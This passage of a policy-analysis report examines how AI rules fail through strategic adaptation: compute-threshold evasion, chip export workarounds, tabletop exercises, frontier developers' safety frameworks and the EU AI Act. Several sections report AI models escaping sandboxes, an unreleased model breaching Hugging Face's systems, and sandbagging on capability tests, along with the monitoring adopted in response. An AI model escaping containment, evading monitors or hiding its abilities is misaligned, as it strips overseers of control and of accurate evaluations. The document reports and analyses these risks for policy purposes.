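An audit like Poudyal's can show that a rule gives no clear answer. But a clear rule can still fail because of strategic adaptation, which is when regulated actors change their behaviour to protect their own interests in response to a rule. This makes testing a policy different from testing wings in a wind tunnel, where an engineer can use the same airflow for every design. AI companies may respond to a law by training different models, moving the work abroad or hiring lobbyists, and the government then faces a scenario that it partly created.

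An option's payoff in a scenario, w(c, s), also depends on how regulated actors respond, r, and their response depends on the option:

$$w\big(c,\ s,\ r(c,s)\big)$$

In the invented licensing table, strict licensing scored 100 points in a takeoff. That score is right only if developers apply for the licences. If half of them move abroad, the score might be 40, and adding more scenarios about the speed of AI progress wouldn't reveal the problem.

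### Training just below the line

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Suppose a law requires outside testing of any model trained with more than T units of computation. Testing costs the developer $30 million, mostly from delay. Five developers plan to train models with 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15 units. Releasing an untested model above 10 units causes $100 million of expected harm, which testing would prevent.

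A regulator who assumes the five plans won't change will set the threshold at 10. That requires testing for the three dangerous models, at a cost of $90 million, and exempts the harmless ones.

But suppose each developer can replace up to three units of training with work that the law doesn't count, such as running the finished model for longer on each answer. This costs $5 million per unit, and the resulting model is as capable and dangerous as the one originally planned. The developer who planned 12 units now trains with 10, replaces the other two for $10 million, and avoids a $30 million test. The developer who planned 11 does the same for $5 million. Only the 15-unit model is too large to fit under the line.

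| Threshold | Total cost if plans stay fixed | Models that undergo testing once developers adapt | Total cost once developers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 units | $150m | 11, 12 and 15 | $105m |
| 10 units | $90m | 15 | $245m |
| 13 units | $230m | None | $310m |

The best of these thresholds is now 7, because the regulator must allow for the three units that developers can hide. The lower threshold also costs less than it first appeared to, because the developers of the two harmless models together spend $15 million to get under it instead of $60 million on tests.

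A threshold of 7 is only a temporary solution. If uncounted methods improve enough to replace six units at the same price, the 11-unit and 12-unit models will fall below that threshold too.

Training just below a threshold isn't always evasion. A developer who planned to use 11 units of computation might use 10 and do nothing to make up the difference, in which case the law has led to a less dangerous model without a test. The amount of computation is the same whether or not the developer is evading the law, so a regulator who sees a cluster of models at 9.9 units needs to test what some of them can do.

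The calculation works because the example gives the price of a workaround, which real regulators seldom know. Someone doing scenario scrutiny can guess at it, or people can play the developers to see what they come up with.

### Games with companies and governments

In a tabletop exercise, players read about a situation and decide what to do over a series of turns, while facilitators work out the consequences. In Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all racing to develop powerful AI.

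*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. AI races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but then had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and unexpected crises could change the direction of AI development.

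Forty-three games is a lot for this field, but they are not independent observations, because they share a basic design. If that design rewards being first, players will race in most of them. The evidence also comes mainly from what facilitators noticed, and some of them helped design the game. The trouble with agreements is probably more informative than the racing, since players negotiated the agreements themselves. Even so, testing whether inspections make an agreement last would require running the game with and without inspectors and keeping everything else the same.

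The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise, and roughly 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. A session can take more than six hours. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and one participant plays the AI, whose goals are drawn at random and may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture.

A player who took part in two runs reports opposite results. In the first, much like Plan A, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. The player attributes this to China having much less leverage than the United States. That is plausible, but if humans had an even chance of winning whichever country led, two runs would still end differently half the time. Organisers could remove some of the luck by using the same draw of goals in both runs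 and repeating the pair with other draws.

The players' abilities also affect the results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who played the AI in one session, points out in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans. Passing an exercise is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works, as it is in a computer simulation. But a safeguard that fails against a human playing a superintelligence would probably fail against a real one, as long as the facilitator was right to let the human's move succeed.

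That last condition is a serious one. Another participant wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but found that these responses depended on quick rulings by the game master. If someone playing a company proposes to train a model in a country with no AI law, the game master has to decide immediately whether enough chips and electricity are available there. Organisers can also rule out a move that spoils the exercise, as the organisers of the American war game Millennium Challenge 2002 did.

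Incentives are harder to reproduce in an exercise than knowledge. A safety researcher who plays a chief executive can agree to a pause without losing any money or facing an angry board. A company's own lawyer would know far more about how the company would respond to a draft law, but has a good reason not to show a regulator the best loophole. Organizers can partly correct for this by scoring the company players on profit and offering a prize for the cheapest legal way around the rule. The prize might attract former employees who know the business and no longer have to protect it.

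### Rehearsing a response

Most government exercises with published results rehearse a response to a crisis rather than test a policy. Officials practise dealing with a scripted crisis, whereas a policy test presents players with a rule and lets those it governs respond freely. A rehearsal can expose a missing phone number or an unclear chain of command, but it provides little evidence about whether a law would have prevented the crisis.

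*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Participants rehearsed a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. RAND asked them to work out what the crisis meant for national security, discuss courses of action their staffs had prepared, and recommend one. All of them played US officials, so nobody had the job of finding a way around the committee's decision.

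Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), come closer to a policy test. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers over two turns. In the first turn, criminals carry out large numbers of cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state has publicly backed and funded. The ministers can put pressure on the developer, but that means admitting a failure and acting against a national asset. In the second turn, the ministers lose this leverage when a rival releases an equally capable open model with few safeguards.

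This is the invented threshold example applied to a whole market. A restriction on FlowGPT might work well until criminals have an alternative. But the organisers wrote the rival model into the script, so the exercise can't show how likely such a model is to appear, or whether pressure on FlowGPT would make the rival more popular.

The officials' problems with information are probably the more reliable finding, because the participants do similar jobs in real life. They spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and wanted agreed thresholds for deciding. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to share. If the threshold for emergency powers is a number of serious incidents, and the developer reports those incidents, the developer has some control over whether the threshold is reached. Shamir and colleagues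 suggest using public funding and procurement to obtain more information.

According to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities simulated a large cyberattack across all G7 countries. The exercise, which ended on 18 May, tested improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops. Testing those improvements was sensible, but the group's press release calls the exercise a success without naming anything that went wrong.

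In October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to the financial system. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had set no date. The exercises would test whether authorities can detect attacks, share information and coordinate in time, according to InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026). Private banks may take part, and officials would use the results to update their instructions for responding to attacks. The official communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, says only that ministers and governors discussed the risks from frontier models and ways to strengthen collective preparedness.

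Private banks' participation would matter because they run much of the system that the authorities are trying to protect. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Sweden's financial supervisor has started a detailed review of how banks and insurers defend themselves. Such a review can reveal an unprotected system that everyone in a tabletop exercise would have assumed was safe.

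### The companies prepare for the day after

Top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios report from October (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

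OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. No company has published any scenarios, session counts or results, so outsiders can't judge how good the exercises are.

The planning includes red-teaming for worst cases, but Curi reports that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would pursue after a catastrophe. They expected Democrats to move fast against AI, and Congress to struggle with the subject and worry about harming an economy that depends heavily on AI investment.

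Companies can adapt strategically to a law that doesn't exist yet by preparing their own proposal. Some AI policy plans assume that a disaster will create the political will for strict rules. These plans should account for the companies' preparations, because if legislators have a few weeks to act and only the companies have a finished proposal, that proposal has a large advantage. Supporters of stricter rules can also draft their bill early and have someone hostile to it look for loopholes while there is time to fix them.

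### Chips designed to fit the rules

Games and rehearsals can only suggest how companies would respond to a policy, but US export controls on AI chips provide a record of how one company did. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell China chips that reached two thresholds at once, one for processing power and one of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reduced the data exchange rate of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing power the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It later modified the more powerful H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

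In August 2022, after the government imposed an early version of the restriction by letter, Nvidia told investors that it was trying to supply Chinese customers with products that didn't need a licence. Officials therefore had notice of the workaround more than a month before they published the full rule.

In October 2023, the department dropped the limit on the link and based its limits on processing power and processing power per area of silicon. It added the second measure to stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones. The new limits covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing power, which made it much worse for training. But it could move data in and out of memory faster than the standard H100, which helps when a finished model is generating long answers. As in the invented example, engineers put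 their effort into something the limit didn't cover.

The US government then changed its position several times. It required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, said in July that it would grant licences, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for a 25% share. The Commerce Department moved applications for such chips to case-by-case review in January 2026. Someone who had tested the 2022 rule only against evasion by China and companies would have missed the possibility that the US government would relax it.

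When the H20 became available again, China's government also discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. A simple game would probably leave this response out, because a player told to get as many chips as possible for China would have bought the H20. A player who also cared about building up Chinese chipmakers might not have.

### Smugglers and substitutes

Other buyers broke the rules. In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald warned in a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, that smuggling could become a serious problem and proposed ways to prevent it. The think tank later estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160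 million worth of Nvidia chips.

A short calculation shows why enforcement is difficult. Suppose a smuggler resells chips at a mark-up of m, as a share of the purchase price, and loses the whole purchase price if officials seize them. If q is the chance of seizure, smuggling breaks even when

$$(1-q)\,m = q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{m}{1+m}$$

If smuggled chips sell at a mark-up of 50%, officials have to seize a third of all shipments to make the trade unprofitable. If the controls work well and chips become scarcer in China, the mark-up might rise to 100%, and officials would then have to seize half. Fines and prison sentences lower these figures, but more effective controls still make evasion more profitable.

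Chinese companies also found substitutes. Some rented computing power in data centres abroad, which the chip rules did not generally forbid. The AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first rule, and wrote software to make better use of their slower links. Huawei expanded production of its own AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned in May 2023 that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones.

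Huang had a large financial interest in his argument, but he was right about the direction of the effect. Judging a policy also requires knowing the size of the effect, because a country can switch to domestic chips and still have far less computing power than it wants. In June 2025, a senior Commerce Department official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is not much more than the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024, and American controls on chip-making equipment were one reason Huawei couldn't make more.

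By October 2026, Chinese models were good enough for criminals to use in serious attacks. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used tools based on DeepSeek and other Chinese models to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The controls clearly did not stop China from developing capable AI. It is much harder to say how much they slowed it, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited access to American chips.

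The people who foresaw these responses had mostly studied the trade closely or made money from it. That suggests an easy way to test a draft rule, which is to give the text to a chip designer, a reseller and a buyer and ask each for the least expensive way to carry on as before. Such a test might have exposed the weakness of the limit on link speed in an afternoon, because a chip designer needed to change only one number to get under it.

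## Developers' conditional safety commitments in adverse scenarios

Nvidia was adapting to a government's rule, but AI developers have also written rules for themselves, which they can change if they find them too burdensome. Most of these rules are conditional commitments, in which the developer promises to take a stated step if its models reach a stated capability or risk level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

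A complete commitment has four parts. The threshold is a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. A test shows whether a model has that capability. The safeguard is what the company must have in place by the time a model reaches the threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers. The last part is what the company will do if the safeguard isn't ready.

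Suppose tests catch 80% of the cases in which a model crosses a threshold, and the safeguard is ready on time in 60% of the cases they catch. A company that always waits for its safeguards will have them in place in 80% of crossings, while one that never waits will have them in 48%. But the two companies behave identically whenever the safeguard is ready on time, so a long record of on-time safeguards doesn't show whether a company would wait for a late one.

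### Five scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from 17 April. The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies handle five adverse scenarios.

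| Scenario | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold before safeguards exist | Must delay only in two special cases | Must hold back release, or halt development at the highest level |
| A rival releases first without safeguards | Has no duty to delay | May weaken safeguards on three conditions |
| Tests are inconclusive, or the model recognises them | Must publish its reasoning | Must assume the worst if a model may be hiding its abilities |
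| Money or a government presses for release | Chief executive and safety officer decide | Executives can overrule safety advisers |
| An incident occurs at another company | No set response | No set response |

OpenAI's text is stricter about missing safeguards. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches its "High" level. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Read literally, this clause would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the standards down, although another clause also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

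Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that once AI dramatically accelerates AI research, developers make a strong argument that even their own chief executives couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that point are more modest, and include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of the model's alignment and a published report with outside review. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

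A careless competitor weakens both policies. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research) if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless. If Anthropic's management wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

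OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. It must also judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". A reasonable argument for this is that guarding one model achieves little if criminals can get an equally capable one elsewhere. But if the rival blocks half of all attacks, OpenAI could meet the last condition by blocking 51%. The protection therefore comes mostly from the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

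OpenAI has a better rule than Anthropic for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests. OpenAI must either find a way to draw out the model's full ability or use "a conservative upper bound" on the result. For example, if a model scores 50 but might be able to score 75, OpenAI should treat it as having passed a threshold of 70. For ordinary ambiguous results, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research. Anthropic has no such default, though it warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

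When there is pressure to release a model, both policies leave the decision to people who are also responsible for the company's revenue. OpenAI's executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide and then inform the board and the trust. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted risk report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. These measures make a bad decision harder to hide but don't prevent it. Neither company has a rule for what to do if a government wants a model released early.

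An accident at another company would not trigger any of the developers' commitments. Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but that clause does not cover a rival's accident. OpenAI promises a review if its own safeguards seem not to be working.

Google DeepMind relies more on a single decision. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, DeepMind can't release a model broadly until an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. Missing safeguards and unclear tests should make that argument harder to write, but the internal body decides what is good enough. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold. ConductAtlas reports that DeepMind acknowledges its security measures bring their full benefit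 only if the whole industry adopts them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited, which would matter most under pressure to release a model.

### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI soon had to apply its strictest clause. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

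The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI halted only partly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some Astra training continued under the strictest security rules, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until they could meet those rules. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

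This kept the promise only if the August security rules count as the "Critical standard" that the framework required. OpenAI can argue that they do, but outsiders couldn't check, because the framework didn't define the standard. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, when Astra already existed.

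AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that version 2 of the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't address how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This closely matches the framework's definition of Critical, but it does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using Astra.

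OpenAI did commit real resources. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The clause seems to have changed what the company did, but less than the word "halt" suggests.

### Break-ins during tests

Most conditional commitments are about release, but in 2026 some models caused problems before release. Axios reports that models from OpenAI and other leading developers escaped their safeguards and test environments. In one case, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

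OpenAI had already warned in its framework that a model able to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. The framework requires safeguards against misaligned models at the High level, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered all training and test runs that used tools. It believes the safeguards then on its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. So OpenAI had suitable safeguards but wasn't using them everywhere it needed them.

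Anthropic's policy was even less relevant because its threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face falls far short of that.

Both companies responded without waiting for a threshold. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built a tool to block attempted escapes and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. In April, it had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

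### Strong inside one company

Isaak Mengesha predicted much of this problem in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*. Mengesha argues that these policies are strong at controlling what one company releases ("local gating") but weak at "global adaptability". For instance, they have no triggers for a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in biological laboratories, or for a model that escapes but can't improve itself. In such a crisis, companies and governments would be discussing their responses for the first time, or acting without knowing one another's reasoning.

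Companies have little reason to fix this on their own. Everyone benefits from better preparation, but the company that slows down or keeps emergency staff on standby bears the burden. Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate cooperation, in which players stopped contributing enough to prevent a disaster once they were unsure where the danger point was. AI developers are in a similar position if each has its own idea of the danger point and can't see how the others would respond.

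The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a filed plan could have required every other developer to check the internet connections of its test environments within two days. Outsiders could easily have verified these checks, which might have exposed weaknesses in other companies' environments.

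The registry is only a proposal, and companies would probably resist it because vague plans leave them more freedom. Mengesha also credits companies' policies with firm promises to halt or withhold release when safeguards are missing. That praise needs updating because it describes Anthropic's older system of safety levels, which Anthropic no longer uses to set requirements for future models.

### How the promises changed

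Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic later loosened parts of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In October 2024 it admitted to completing one set of tests three days late, and it doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. The ability became a "checkpoint" for further study, because Anthropic no longer thought the level of ability it had first specified required those safeguards. The May 2025 version of the policy allowed for late safeguards,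 with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a sabotage risk report anyway. The biggest change came on 24 February, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy and dropped its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. It explained that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

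The threshold for automated research also changed repeatedly. Anthropic now counts it as crossed if AI helps double the rate of progress, so that two years' normal progress happens in one. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

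METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

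On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Meeting the threshold didn't require a halt. It might have triggered Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead, but with a rival as capable as OpenAI, the company could reasonably say it lacked clear evidence of a lead.

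OpenAI's revisions are more mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI started tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger and stopped tracking persuasion, which it said didn't fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as having stronger requirements. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the warning about Astra, OpenAI announced another rewrite and said it needed an approach that covered training as well as release.

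Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The latest adds a new kind of capability level and a higher security standard, and Frontier Risk considers it an improvement overall. Developers have therefore not always weakened their rules as their models approached capability thresholds.

### Updating, or backing out

The favourable reading is that the companies learned something. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test for automated research, and keeping a bad test because of an old promise does not make a company safer. The argument about rivals also has some merit, and Anthropic had warned in its earlier policies that it might revise key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. Amodei (2026) has since called, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for laws limiting the speed of AI development across the industry. A company that only wanted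 to escape its promises would have little reason to ask for such laws, though a leading company may also gain from rules that slow its rivals.

A sceptical reading is that developers keep these commitments only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment two weeks after saying it was getting hard to rule out that its models had reached an important threshold. The situation it gave as its reason had not yet arisen. OpenAI promised to halt if a model reached a level that none had reached at the time. When one did, OpenAI partly paused and released the model within a month.

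Revisions alone can't show whether a company is honestly updating or keeps only the promises that demand little of it, because either kind of company would be likely to make them. Suppose an honest company would loosen a rule near a threshold 60% of the time, and the other kind would do so 90% of the time. Seeing a rule loosened would then favour the sceptical explanation by only 1.5 to 1. If the honest company had a 50% chance of sitting through a six-month delay while a rival sold a similar model, and the other company had a 5% chance, seeing such a delay would favour the honest explanation by 10 to 1.

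No developer has faced that test in public. The Astra delay was short, and OpenAI finished its safeguards quickly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model in November. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the delay doesn't look expensive.

A company that is honestly updating should sometimes make a rule stricter even when that costs it money. It should also replace a dropped safeguard with something that covers the same danger, and publish its reasons before it knows how its next model did on the tests. OpenAI's monitoring passes the first check. Anthropic's February rewrite does worse on the second, because publishing a risk report doesn't cover the same danger as a promise to pause.

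The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that the delay could grow. If each model takes 90 days to contribute to the next, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 16%. If AI shortens the cycle to 14 days, the same wait will double it. This commitment may be a better test of whether developers keep their promises, because the wait will slow Anthropic proportionally more as AI improves faster, and competitors will be able to see whether it still waits.

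## AI rules overtaken by developments their drafters did not expect

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite a safety policy in weeks, but legislators usually need years to amend a law. Old AI laws are therefore useful evidence about planning, because they had to be applied in a future their drafters did not expect. The European Union's AI Act is the best case to study because many of its drafts are public, so readers can see what the drafters assumed at each stage and when somebody first told them about a problem.

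### Sorting AI by its intended use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It took much of the wording from EU safety law for products such as lifts and toys. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the Commission wanted to ban a few practices, put strict duties on "high-risk" systems and lighter duties on some others, and leave the rest to voluntary codes.

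A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intended it for a listed use in one of eight areas, such as education, hiring, policing and border control. The Commission could later add uses within those areas but not a ninth area.

Regulating a system by its intended use works for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for a model that can rank applicants, write adverts and fix computer code, because the model's maker has no particular use in mind. The proposal also put most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system for sale. A small firm that built a hiring tool on somebody else's model might have to answer for training data it had never seen.

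Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also found a loophole in the proposed ban on manipulative AI. The ban covered systems intended to distort people's behaviour, so a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and let the customer configure it to manipulate people.

### From an exemption to a separate chapter

In November 2021 Slovenia held the presidency of the Council, which represents national governments. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that general-purpose AI has no intended purpose and that selling it should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The drafters had noticed the problem within seven months, and their first response was to make the gap an explicit exemption.

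France took over the presidency and in May 2022 proposed new articles on general-purpose systems. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, argued for putting duties on the original developers. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it warned that such systems can spread to new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts".

The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on general-purpose and generative models. The final Act, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. All providers of these models have some transparency duties, and providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

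Slow negotiations helped here. If the institutions had quickly adopted the Slovenian text, the EU would have had a law that exempted the model behind ChatGPT just as the public started using it.

### The Act in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

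The high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, still don't apply. Companies were supposed to follow harmonised standards, technical documents that spell out how to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

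*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force six days before the original deadline. Legislators blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

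Some systems will be exempt from the new requirements for longer. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design.

The Omnibus also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

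### What a stress test could have found

A fair retrospective test can use only information that was public when the Commission made its proposal. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and by March 2021 several hundred applications were using it. In September 2020, researchers published a study of how extremists might use GPT-3, and in December others showed that language models could reveal private information from their training data.

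Officials could have tested the proposal against a scenario in which many products depend on a few general models, which would only have extended an existing trend. They could then have asked which risk category such a model belonged to and who was responsible for it. The proposal did not answer either question well. This gap, like those in Poudyal's university documents, was visible in the text, so officials could have found it without predicting ChatGPT.

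Outsiders quickly noticed the problem with the European Commission's proposed AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) recommended assessing all of a system's risks instead of classifying it by a single use. In August 2021, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues' *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021) made the related point that the way regulators identify high-risk systems might have to change over time.

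But the Slovenian presidency saw the same gap as the critics and chose the opposite solution. A stress test that rated the proposal "Modify" would not have settled which solution to adopt.

The drafters did not ban sexual deepfakes, though doing so would have required even less foresight, since an app called DeepNude was producing such images in 2019. Commission officials' examples of manipulative AI were an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers working too long and a talking doll that encourages children to do dangerous things. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that these examples "border on the fantastical". The doll seems less far-fetched now that companies sell toys with chatbots inside, but neither example would have led the drafters to consider sexual deepfakes.

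The delay to the standards was an ordinary project risk. Whatever officials believed about AI, they could have asked what would happen if the standards took two years longer than planned.

### What the same test would have got wrong

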